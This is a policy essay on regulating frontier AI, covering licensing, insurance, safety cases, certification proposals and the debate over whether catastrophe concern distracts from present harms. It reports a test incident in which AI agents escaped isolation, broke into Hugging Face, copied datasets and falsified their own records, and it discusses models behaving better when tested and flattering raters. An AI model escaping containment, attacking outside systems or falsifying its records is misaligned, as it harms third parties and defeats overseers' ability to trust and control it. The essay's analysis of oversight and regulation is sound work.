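2. A frontier model can cause severe harm where there is none of these.
3. Laws that apply only after harm has occurred are not enough to prevent harm of that severity.
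4. Therefore some authority needs powers over frontier developers themselves, before harm occurs.

Sector regulators' authority mostly depends on a product or a use, as with the American rules for cars and medical devices. But some regulate an activity on a site. A nuclear regulator supervises a research reactor that sells no electricity, because operating a reactor is dangerous in itself. Legislators could likewise treat the training and testing of frontier models as a sector. On that view, the argument is for creating a new sector regulator, and the disagreement with people who favour sector regulation is smaller than it sounds.

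The break-in proves that a model can harm outsiders before it is a product, but not that the harm can be severe, since the agents copied some datasets and injured nobody. Their aim also limited the damage, because getting information about a scoring program didn't require attacking a hospital, for example. Predicting a catastrophe from this case means assuming that more capable agents will some day pursue an aim that requires serious damage, or cause it by accident while pursuing another aim. This is plausible, particularly as OpenAI's isolation failed to contain models that are already out of date, but it is an extrapolation from one well-documented case and several less documented ones.

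Much therefore depends on whether existing law would deter or stop a larger incident.

### Replies from existing law and from sector rules

Hacking is already a crime, but the main federal computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. Prosecutors could charge an engineer who deliberately used agents to attack Hugging Face, but the statute is much harder to apply to an engineer who isolated the agents badly.

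Civil liability fits better, because it can cover carelessness. Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked, and OpenAI identified itself as the culprit and could easily pay for the damage. Each incident also strengthens later claims, since no developer can now call an escape from a test environment unforeseeable. For break-ins of this size, the threat of a lawsuit may well be enough to make companies more careful. It works less well when the loss is larger than the company could pay. Victims must also find out who harmed them, and another developer might not have come forward.

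Cybersecurity rules protect potential targets of attack. Existing regulators can require hospitals and banks to keep their software up to date, which makes them safer from both AI agents and human criminals. But this approach makes everyone who might be attacked pay for protection, when a few developers could reduce the danger at its source. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that the public should not have to bear the cost of OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

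California's suit against OpenAI is perhaps the strongest evidence that old laws can deal with such incidents. Four months after the break-in, the state was in court with a claim that required no special statute. The deception claim, however, depends on what OpenAI told the public. A developer that openly admitted its tests were badly contained would be just as dangerous and much harder to accuse of deception. The public nuisance claim avoids that problem, but judges may be reluctant to extend it to software tests. Under either claim, the state could sue only after the attack.

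Some reply more broadly that sector rules should be the default, and that one frightening incident is a poor reason to abandon them. In December 2024, a US House task force with 12 members from each party recommended regulating AI by sector and use, according to Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, likewise would normally apply existing laws to AI applications within each industry. He thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is cautious about new regulation. He objects to the more ambitious proposals on practical grounds. For example, a ban on AI that improves itself would have to specify whether an engineer breaks it by using a coding agent to speed up training. He also doubts that insurers can price risks with so little history.

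Yet Lorica supports several rules that no existing sector regulator could enforce. He considers security requirements for training environments the least controversial of the proposals. He also wants developers to monitor agents for unauthorised activity, report serious incidents involving internal models, and let independent evaluators examine those models. He wants the evaluators to resemble Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, rather than the credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks selling them.

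Even a sceptic who starts from sector rules accepts that developers must have some duties. Lorica's default remains sound for applications, where a regulator can see who uses the system and for what. There is a good case for an exception where a model can do harm before it has any application, and this case supports the modest duties on his list fairly directly. It gives much less support to licensing, which would require developers to get permission to train or release a model, because secure testing and compulsory reports might prevent most of the harm with less burden on developers.

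### The federal position after the November elections

No comprehensive federal AI law exists. In June, Congress was beginning to debate a bipartisan bill on frontier AI while the Trump administration was using an executive order to discourage state AI laws, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). The order exempts some subjects, such as child safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong legislation much more likely than before, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature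 or enough votes to override a veto. A federal law could also weaken existing rules, because California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress adopted California's definition of a reportable incident and barred the states from going further, an attack like the one in July might not have to be reported anywhere in the country.

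## Proposals to certify frontier models as aircraft and medicines are certified

Neither California nor the European Union requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Several proposals would require this, mostly by borrowing from industries such as aviation and medicine, where companies need permission to sell their products.

### Licences before training or release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, is an early statement of the idea. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty to register and report, and enforcement that could extend to licences for releasing or even developing a model.

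Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a system might develop. At first, a company would notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computing power. Later it might have to submit a safety case for the run, and eventually regulators could refuse permission, as they can for a rocket launch. Regulators would make a second decision at release, when they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if independent tests didn't show that the model was acceptably safe.

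Belfield argues for judging a model before it exists, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when a thief could already copy it. The Hugging Face break-in is another reason to judge models early, because a licence that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's internal prototype.

Belfield would enforce the rules by letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run might not answer in time. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but nothing about the computation it was running. The scheme assumes that frontier training will stay so expensive that only five to ten companies can attempt it. More efficient algorithms, or training spread over many small sites,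 would weaken it.

Legislators have shown little interest in rules this strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks American state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest made little progress, while modest bills close to existing industry practice became law.

### Drug trials, certified countries and compulsory insurance

Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then thousands, and regulators can stop the process at any stage. A developer could likewise release a model to vetted testers, then to a limited number of customers, and finally to the public.

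Staged release would work well for harms that show up in ordinary use. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to one user in 1,000, a stage with 100,000 users would produce about 100 cases. It would work badly for weapons misuse, because if one user in a million wanted to build a weapon, the same stage would have only about a 10% chance of including such a person, and vetting users would lower that chance. Speed is also a problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives seven to eight years as the typical time for a drug candidate to get through the regulatory process, and few frontier models stay in use for even half that long.

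Civil aviation also has a way to certify countries instead of firms. The UN's aviation body audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries can restrict flights from a country that supervises them badly. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2023. An international body would check each country's rules and enforcement, and each country would supervise its own developers. In Belfield's version, a country without a certified system couldn't import advanced chips.

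The international body would need little access to companies' secrets, which makes the idea easier for governments to accept. But the threat is weakest against the United States, which designs most of the chips. A model that anyone can download is also much harder to keep out than an aircraft from an uncertified country, which an airport can turn away.

Compulsory insurance would rely on private insurers to judge the risk. If a developer with $20 billion in assets had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $200 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss would be only $20 million, and it would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the law required full cover, an insurer would charge at least $200 million a year and could offer a discount for better precautions.

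Insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can more than make up for this under the right conditions. (Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.) Under Trout's proposal, the law would require cover only for catastrophic risks, preferably from a single specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers, and would bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

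Joint ownership would give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents, but also a reason to keep the required precautions cheap. A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. If it were one in 100, the fair premium would be $2 billion. Insurers do sometimes cover risks with little history, and Trout cites their experience with nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. But no single insurer could pay out $200 billion, so the government would probably have to cover the largest losses.

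### What Hassabis, Altman and Amodei proposed in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all called for independent testing of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described their plans as "remarkably similar", but the three leaders disagree about whether a failed test should stop a release.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as the FAA can ground a plane. Axios reported that this power would exist from the first day, but the company's detailed proposal, Anthropic (2026), says policymakers could start with a more limited one. One option would let the agency act only through the courts. Another would let it act on specified violations, such as an evaluator's finding of significant risk, but not on its own opinion of the danger.

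The rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups without customers, which are exempt from most of California's law.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that developers at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model would have to pass them before entering the American market. The body would update its tests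 perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers hadn't seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee such organisations, though it has no obvious expertise in pathogens.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an American-led international forum that would set standards and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He based the idea on aviation standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to *Global rules for artificial intelligence*. For the United States, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal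 body. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

| Plan | Who tests | Whether a failed test stops a release | Washington's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A federal agency, or private evaluators it authorises | Yes | Can block or reverse a release |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body working with federal agencies | Not at first, but later yes | Oversees the body |
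| OpenAI | CAISI | No | Tests models and recommends safeguards |

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the strength of OpenAI's requirement depends on CAISI's ability to keep up with reviews. If five developers each released eight models or major updates a year, and each review took 30 days, CAISI would on average have more than three reviews running at once. Khan also warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

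The administration was already intervening ad hoc, even though officials publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI". Axios counted two interventions that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. A plan for a standards body with federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body of their own (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By late that month they planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

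A voluntary body would have less power over AI developers than FINRA has over brokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, so expulsion can put a broker out of business, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary body and carry on as before. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had recommended in July that governments accept the companies' help with standards, provided that governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

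### How a frontier safety case argues

Whoever runs the tests also needs a way to decide whether the results are good enough. Safety cases are the main candidate, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

The simplest kind is an inability argument, that the model can't cause the harm even when someone tries to make it. The developer describes how the harm might happen, breaks it into steps and tests whether the model helps with each one. For a biological weapon, the developer might give two groups of novices harmless laboratory tasks similar in difficulty to the real steps, letting one group use the model and the other only the internet.

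In a trial with 50 people in each group, six might succeed with the model and five without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 percentage points fewer successes with the model to about 14 more, so the model might have more than doubled the success rate. A larger trial would narrow the interval but take longer, and the developer would still have to show that the substitute tasks resemble the real ones.

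Once a model is capable enough, inability arguments stop working and the developer must argue instead that its safeguards hold. Suppose the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and a separate filter catches 99% of the answers that get through. If the two fail independently, one request in 10,000 succeeds. An attacker who could keep trying would have an even chance of success after about 7,000 attempts, so the developer must also show that it notices and bans such users. The failures may not be independent, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the filter, and once someone finds a disguise that works, others can copy it.

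A control argument is the claim that monitoring would stop a model even if it tried to escape or deceive its developer. OpenAI could not have honestly made that argument about its July tests, in which agents falsified some of their own records.

### A weapons hazard from cause to evidence

Feakins and colleagues say that, besides starting too late, frontier safety cases depart from older engineering practice in other ways. One published template, for example, gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Other work splits training and release into separate cases, although decisions about one affect the other. The criticism matters because researchers justify safety cases by pointing to nuclear power and aviation, and they can't rely on the record of those industries if they don't use their methods.

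Feakins and colleagues offer an example of their own. The hazard is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they follow it through these steps:

1. The ability comes from relevant science in the training text. There is too much text for developers to remove the hazard completely.
2. Developers reduce the risk by having people rate the model's answers and training it to prefer the ones they rate highly. This teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, but imperfectly.
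3. They reduce the remaining risk by training the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. A named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept what is left. That includes side effects, such as a model that has learned to flatter the people who rate it.

The safety case then sets this out as a diagram. The top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it is the claim that the developer has controlled the weapons hazard. That claim is split into claims about controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, each of which needs supporting data or results. The evidence could be a study of the effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training text for development, tests of the safeguards for deployment, and monitoring records for the period afterwards.

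This is better than an argument assembled just before release, because it makes the developer consider filtering while it is still possible. But a reviewer can tell whether the filtering worked only by testing the finished model, so the case still depends on the same uncertain tests.

The example also leaves open how much remaining risk the owner may accept. Risk normally combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would rule out release. They turn instead to a British principle that a company must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This avoids the problem of infinite severity, but somebody still has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk, and nobody has good figures for weapons.

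### Where the comparison with aircraft and medicines fails

Because a frontier model is general-purpose, it can have no single intended use. The 2026 plans instead rely on tests for particular dangers, which Anthropic lists as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A certificate based on these tests would show that assessors had looked for four dangers and not found them, but it would not be evidence that the model gives sound medical advice.

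Regulators could already write some operating conditions into an approval, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit who uses it and which tools it can reach. Regulators can't specify what users will type, though. The makers of a runway camera can list the kinds of bad weather it may face, but a model also faces attackers who study it for weaknesses. Developers of open-weight models permanently lose even the ability to limit access, because users can run their own copies and strip out the safeguards.

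There will never be useful accident statistics for catastrophes, since nobody could wait for enough of them to happen. Aviation has the same problem with its rarest failures, but engineers can divide aircraft hardware into parts and test them separately, and nobody knows how to do that with a language model. Statistics on near misses don't exist yet, but they could be collected. If every developer had to report each time it lost control of an agent in testing, along with how many tests it ran, regulators could at least see whether the rate was rising.

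Frontier models change often largely because companies choose, for commercial reasons, to keep updating them and connecting them to new tools. A developer could instead freeze a model's weights. OpenAI proposes thresholds for deciding when a new version needs another evaluation, similar to the FDA's change control plans. These thresholds will be hard to write because a little extra training or one new tool can bring out an ability that the first evaluation missed. Still, regulators could start with cautious thresholds and relax them as they learn more.

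Certification also needs independent assessors, and Anthropic concedes that a mature group of them doesn't exist yet. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the least demanding evaluator, and suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones at random. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own engineers to help certify the 737 MAX shows why independence matters. Khan thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry. More money would help more here than anywhere else in the comparison, but money alone would not produce an agreed way to measure loss of control, which Khan says is also lacking.

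### Whether sector certification builds what frontier testing needs

Some methods in these proposals exist only because governments spent decades regulating dangerous industries. That is the best evidence for the view that money spent on sector certification also prepares a country for catastrophic risk. Feakins and colleagues identify several more methods that could transfer. Engineers keep hazard logs, which record each danger and who is responsible for reducing it. They also set safety integrity levels, which require stronger protection where the risk is greater. Frontier developers have similar levels, but without the industry standards that normally support them.

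However, past spending has already paid for these methods, and a frontier testing team can borrow them cheaply. Another million dollars for brake inspectors would not necessarily produce more of them. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative techniques to work poorly on frontier models, and they note that safety and security have historically been separate fields. A safety engineer mostly studies faults and mistakes, while someone testing a model for weapons misuse has to think about an opponent. The staffing of the European AI Office's safety unit reflects this difference, with technical staff coming particularly from cybersecurity.

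The argument is stronger when sector regulators work on machine learning itself. An aviation authority that learns how to judge training data, or a vehicle regulator that learns when to trust a simulation, gains skills that a frontier team could use. But if a government mainly wants to reduce catastrophic risk, it would probably do better to lend a few experienced assessors to the testing body than to expand a sector regulator and hope that the knowledge spreads.

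### Whether a certificate would mislead people or protect large firms

Axios observes that the large developers already have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while smaller rivals don't. Khan calls OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. How much this matters depends on who has to pay. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a $10 million review would take at most 1% of the research budget of a company that qualified through its spending. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, but he defines the frontier by performance, so a small open-source group that built an excellent model cheaply would face the full process.

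Large firms could gain more from influencing the tests. Khan notes that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to persuasion by whoever knows the most, currently the leading developers. A government agency writing binding rules would normally have to publish its proposals, take comments and give reasons, but a body run by three competitors would not have to unless a law required it.

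The other objection is that people would trust a certificate too much. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had missed the hazard, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues cite the review when they warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms what everyone already believes. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has argued for similar reasons that developers should focus on gathering evidence about risk instead of making a case for safety.

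Suppose that one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly fails 5% of the rest. A model that fails then has a 61% chance of being dangerous. One that passes still has a 3.4% chance, which is far too high if the danger is a pandemic. If models recognise the test and behave better during it, so that it catches only 30% of the dangerous ones, a model that passes has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous, not much lower than the 10% chance for an untested model. One that fails still has a 40% chance.

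Regulators therefore have good reason to delay a model that fails a test, but only weak reason to trust one that passes. A law could let an agency block failing models without having it certify the others. Anthropic also proposes that complying with federal rules should not make a developer immune from state liability claims, so a company whose model passed and then caused harm could still have to pay damages.

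## Whether concern about catastrophe takes attention from present harms

Reviewing frontier models before release would use expertise, legislators' time and public concern that could go to other problems. Many critics think the fear of catastrophe already takes too much of all three, leaving too little for people AI is harming now. For years people mostly asserted or denied this "distraction hypothesis", but since 2023 a few researchers have tried to test it.

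### The argument and who makes it

The argument has four premises:

1. Attention to AI is limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes a share of it.
3. Without such talk, that share would have gone to the harms AI causes now.
4. Present harms deserve it more.

The third premise is easy to overlook. A newspaper that drops a story about rogue AI might replace it with one about house prices, which would not help people rejected by biased recruitment software. The fourth premise depends on probabilities and values. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely can accept the other three premises and still welcome the shift of attention away from present harms.

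The complaint that concern about catastrophe distracts from AI's present harms predates ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quoted Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The complaint became much more common in 2023, after prominent researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of the journal *Nature* responded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation could never recover.

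*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other versions of this argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks extinction is very unlikely and says the scenario takes the focus off more important things. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted current problems to get full attention. His view is in some tension with Gebru's, because if talk of extinction served AI companies so well, a Meta executive would have had little reason to play it down.

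*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how concern about catastrophe would distract from present harms. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only some dangers, and funders have to choose between them. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so a dramatic topic can draw everyone's attention at once. The paper compares extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which gets little money because it is so improbable. It supports continuing some research on existential risk and objects only to making it a global priority.

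Rules to prevent catastrophe could conflict with rules to address present harms even if regulators had unlimited attention. For example, restricting the release of open-weight models might stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, holds a more moderate position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write on its behalf that they take long-term risks seriously but reject them as the sole focus. They mainly criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that if one counts everybody who might ever live, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction outweighs any benefit to people alive today, so present harms never take priority. They add that the probabilities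 in these calculations are personal judgements that look like data when expressed mathematically.

They also say this school of thought has outsized resources. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of the effective altruism movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

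The objection to longtermist arithmetic is good, but it applies to few actual policies. California's law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and people can want to prevent those without counting future generations. The funding figures show that catastrophe researchers have rich supporters, but not that the same donors would otherwise have paid for work on biased software.

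### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear catastrophe make the reverse accusation, that campaigns about everyday harms use up the political will they need. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* mostly rejects both accusations, but holds that if either concern is hurting the other, "ethics" campaigns are doing the damage. According to the post, the word "safety" has become so unpopular with the US administration and many in Congress that they are hard to reach, although they will discuss existential risk once somebody explains it. A reader's comment below the post argues that people who think bias is the real problem with AI will work on fixing bias, and may draw money and talent away from research on controlling more capable systems.

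There is little evidence from Europe that regulating everyday uses of AI weakens legislators' support for rules on catastrophic risk. When European legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because of the cost to companies, they left the duties for frontier models in place. A long fight over recruitment software could still leave legislators tired of AI, and companies annoyed by everyday rules might lobby against all AI rules.

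Concern about everyday harms may even supply the public support that catastrophic-risk policy lacks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This is useful to campaigners, but people worried about everyday harms may not go on to support catastrophic-risk policy. Somebody worried about losing a job to AI may want retraining or a ban on layoffs, and have no interest in whether a laboratory tests its models for help with pathogens.

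### The survey experiments

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in PNAS. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

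In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table shows the average change in ratings from reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of tests.

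| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four tests would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

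Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but didn't clearly make them less worried about anything else. In every group of Study 3, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction hypothesis, and its corrected P value of 0.051 just missed the usual threshold. Study 3 was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a slight rise, and its figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind is probably small.

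*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the finding "rather definitive" and says the results show that existential headlines clearly increase concern about immediate harms. That overstates the evidence, because the increase survived the correction only in Study 1. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

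The experiments have other limits. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage. Ratings also don't require a choice, since a participant can give every harm nine out of ten. The first two studies did ask people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a choice, but the article's tests of distraction use the ratings. The article gives effect sizes only for the existential headlines, so it leaves untested the opposite complaint, that concern about present harms takes attention from catastrophe.

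### From public opinion to government

Public worry about every AI harm might rise at once, but a minister with room for one AI bill this year has to choose one subject. Lobbyists, donors and officials also influence that choice, and their priorities may differ from those of survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accordingly takes the PNAS result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

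Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, once argued that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms. He now thinks he was wrong about its effect on both people's opinions and the coalitions that lobby governments. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

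Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They examine effects that critics attribute to the catastrophe debate, including more investment in AI, policy debates dominated by executives, and laws about imaginary future systems. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of catastrophe caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew about eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Policymakers have also addressed present harms. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses, and Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

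They concede that some distraction is possible: a developer worried about bias might spend its effort on cleaning the training data, which would do little against a model that pursues its own goals. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Their examples refute the strong claim that politicians have stopped caring about present harms, but can't show how many more laws on those harms there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction.

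A review from late 2023, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely, used several kinds of data to try to measure whether concern about catastrophe takes attention from present harms. It found that web searches for critics of present-day AI and their organisations mostly held steady or rose after the risk of extinction from AI became news that spring. In a statistical model of these searches, an increase of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. Critics also gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before.

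Searches and follower counts also measure public interest, so they add little evidence about governments. The reviewer, who works in AI governance and is closer to the catastrophe camp, called each kind of evidence weak and admitted that the statistical model left out other likely causes. Funding is better evidence because donors can't spend the same dollar twice. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than double its largest earlier grant to the group. Ten American foundations then promised over $200 million for work on present harms. But grants take months to arrange, so they might not yet have reflected a shift in attention that spring. Alarm about extinction may even have increased funding for work on present harms by prompting some of these donors to act.

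The reviewer did find one sign of distraction. At the Bletchley summit in Britain, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The reviewer discounted this because an international summit naturally focuses on global dangers. That is reasonable, but ministers and officials still spent months preparing for the summit.

### What 21 policy documents cover

A 2026 study scored 21 laws, declarations and company frameworks against 29 kinds of risk. A document received a zero if it did not mention the risk, a one if it mentioned it, a two if it contained specific provisions, and a three if it also provided for enforcement. The average over all 609 combinations was 0.64. When the risks were grouped into eight broad categories, 58% of the resulting scores were zeros and 2% were threes.

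Coverage averaged 1.04 for keeping AI systems under control, 0.85 for governance and institutions, 0.73 for security and conflict, 0.35 for harms to people and society, and 0.30 for economic harms. These scores only partly fit the distraction hypothesis. Control and security scored more than twice as high as harms to people and the economy, but the governance category, which includes companies' capture of their regulators, scored higher than security.

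The author instead explains the pattern by arguing that policies tend to cover risks that existing institutions already know how to handle. AI companies already test their models, so a rule about testing is easy to write. There is no equivalent routine for mass unemployment, and responding to it would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. On this account, economic harms would have scored just as badly even if nobody had worried about rogue AI.

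That explanation is plausible, but the scores can't prove it. The author chose the documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which would raise the scores for catastrophe whatever governments cared about. Company frameworks counted as much as statutes, and some of the highest scores for control went to frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote for themselves. The comparison also leaves out most ordinary law, such as rules on discrimination and medical devices, so people have more protection from present harms than a list of AI policies suggests. And one person's scores at one time can't show whether attention moved from one subject to another.

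The evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that talk of catastrophe has greatly reduced public concern about present harms. It is a much weaker guide to what officials and legislators would have done without such talk.

### Attempts to end the dispute

Several scholars have argued that people focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophe shouldn't be opponents. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed reconciling them through their shared interest in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave each side a practical reason to care about the other's work. Policies and partnerships formed now could affect how governments handle more powerful systems later, and people working on current problems could use the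 other side's forecasts. These arguments give each side reason to value the other's work, but they don't show that the work is a good use of additional money.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, attributed some of the dispute to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which they replaced with four separate scales: how advanced the AI is, and how distant, certain and extreme its effects are. Facial recognition already exists, for example, but the constant surveillance it enables might change people's expectations of privacy for generations, an effect that someone who sorts problems into only two groups can easily miss.

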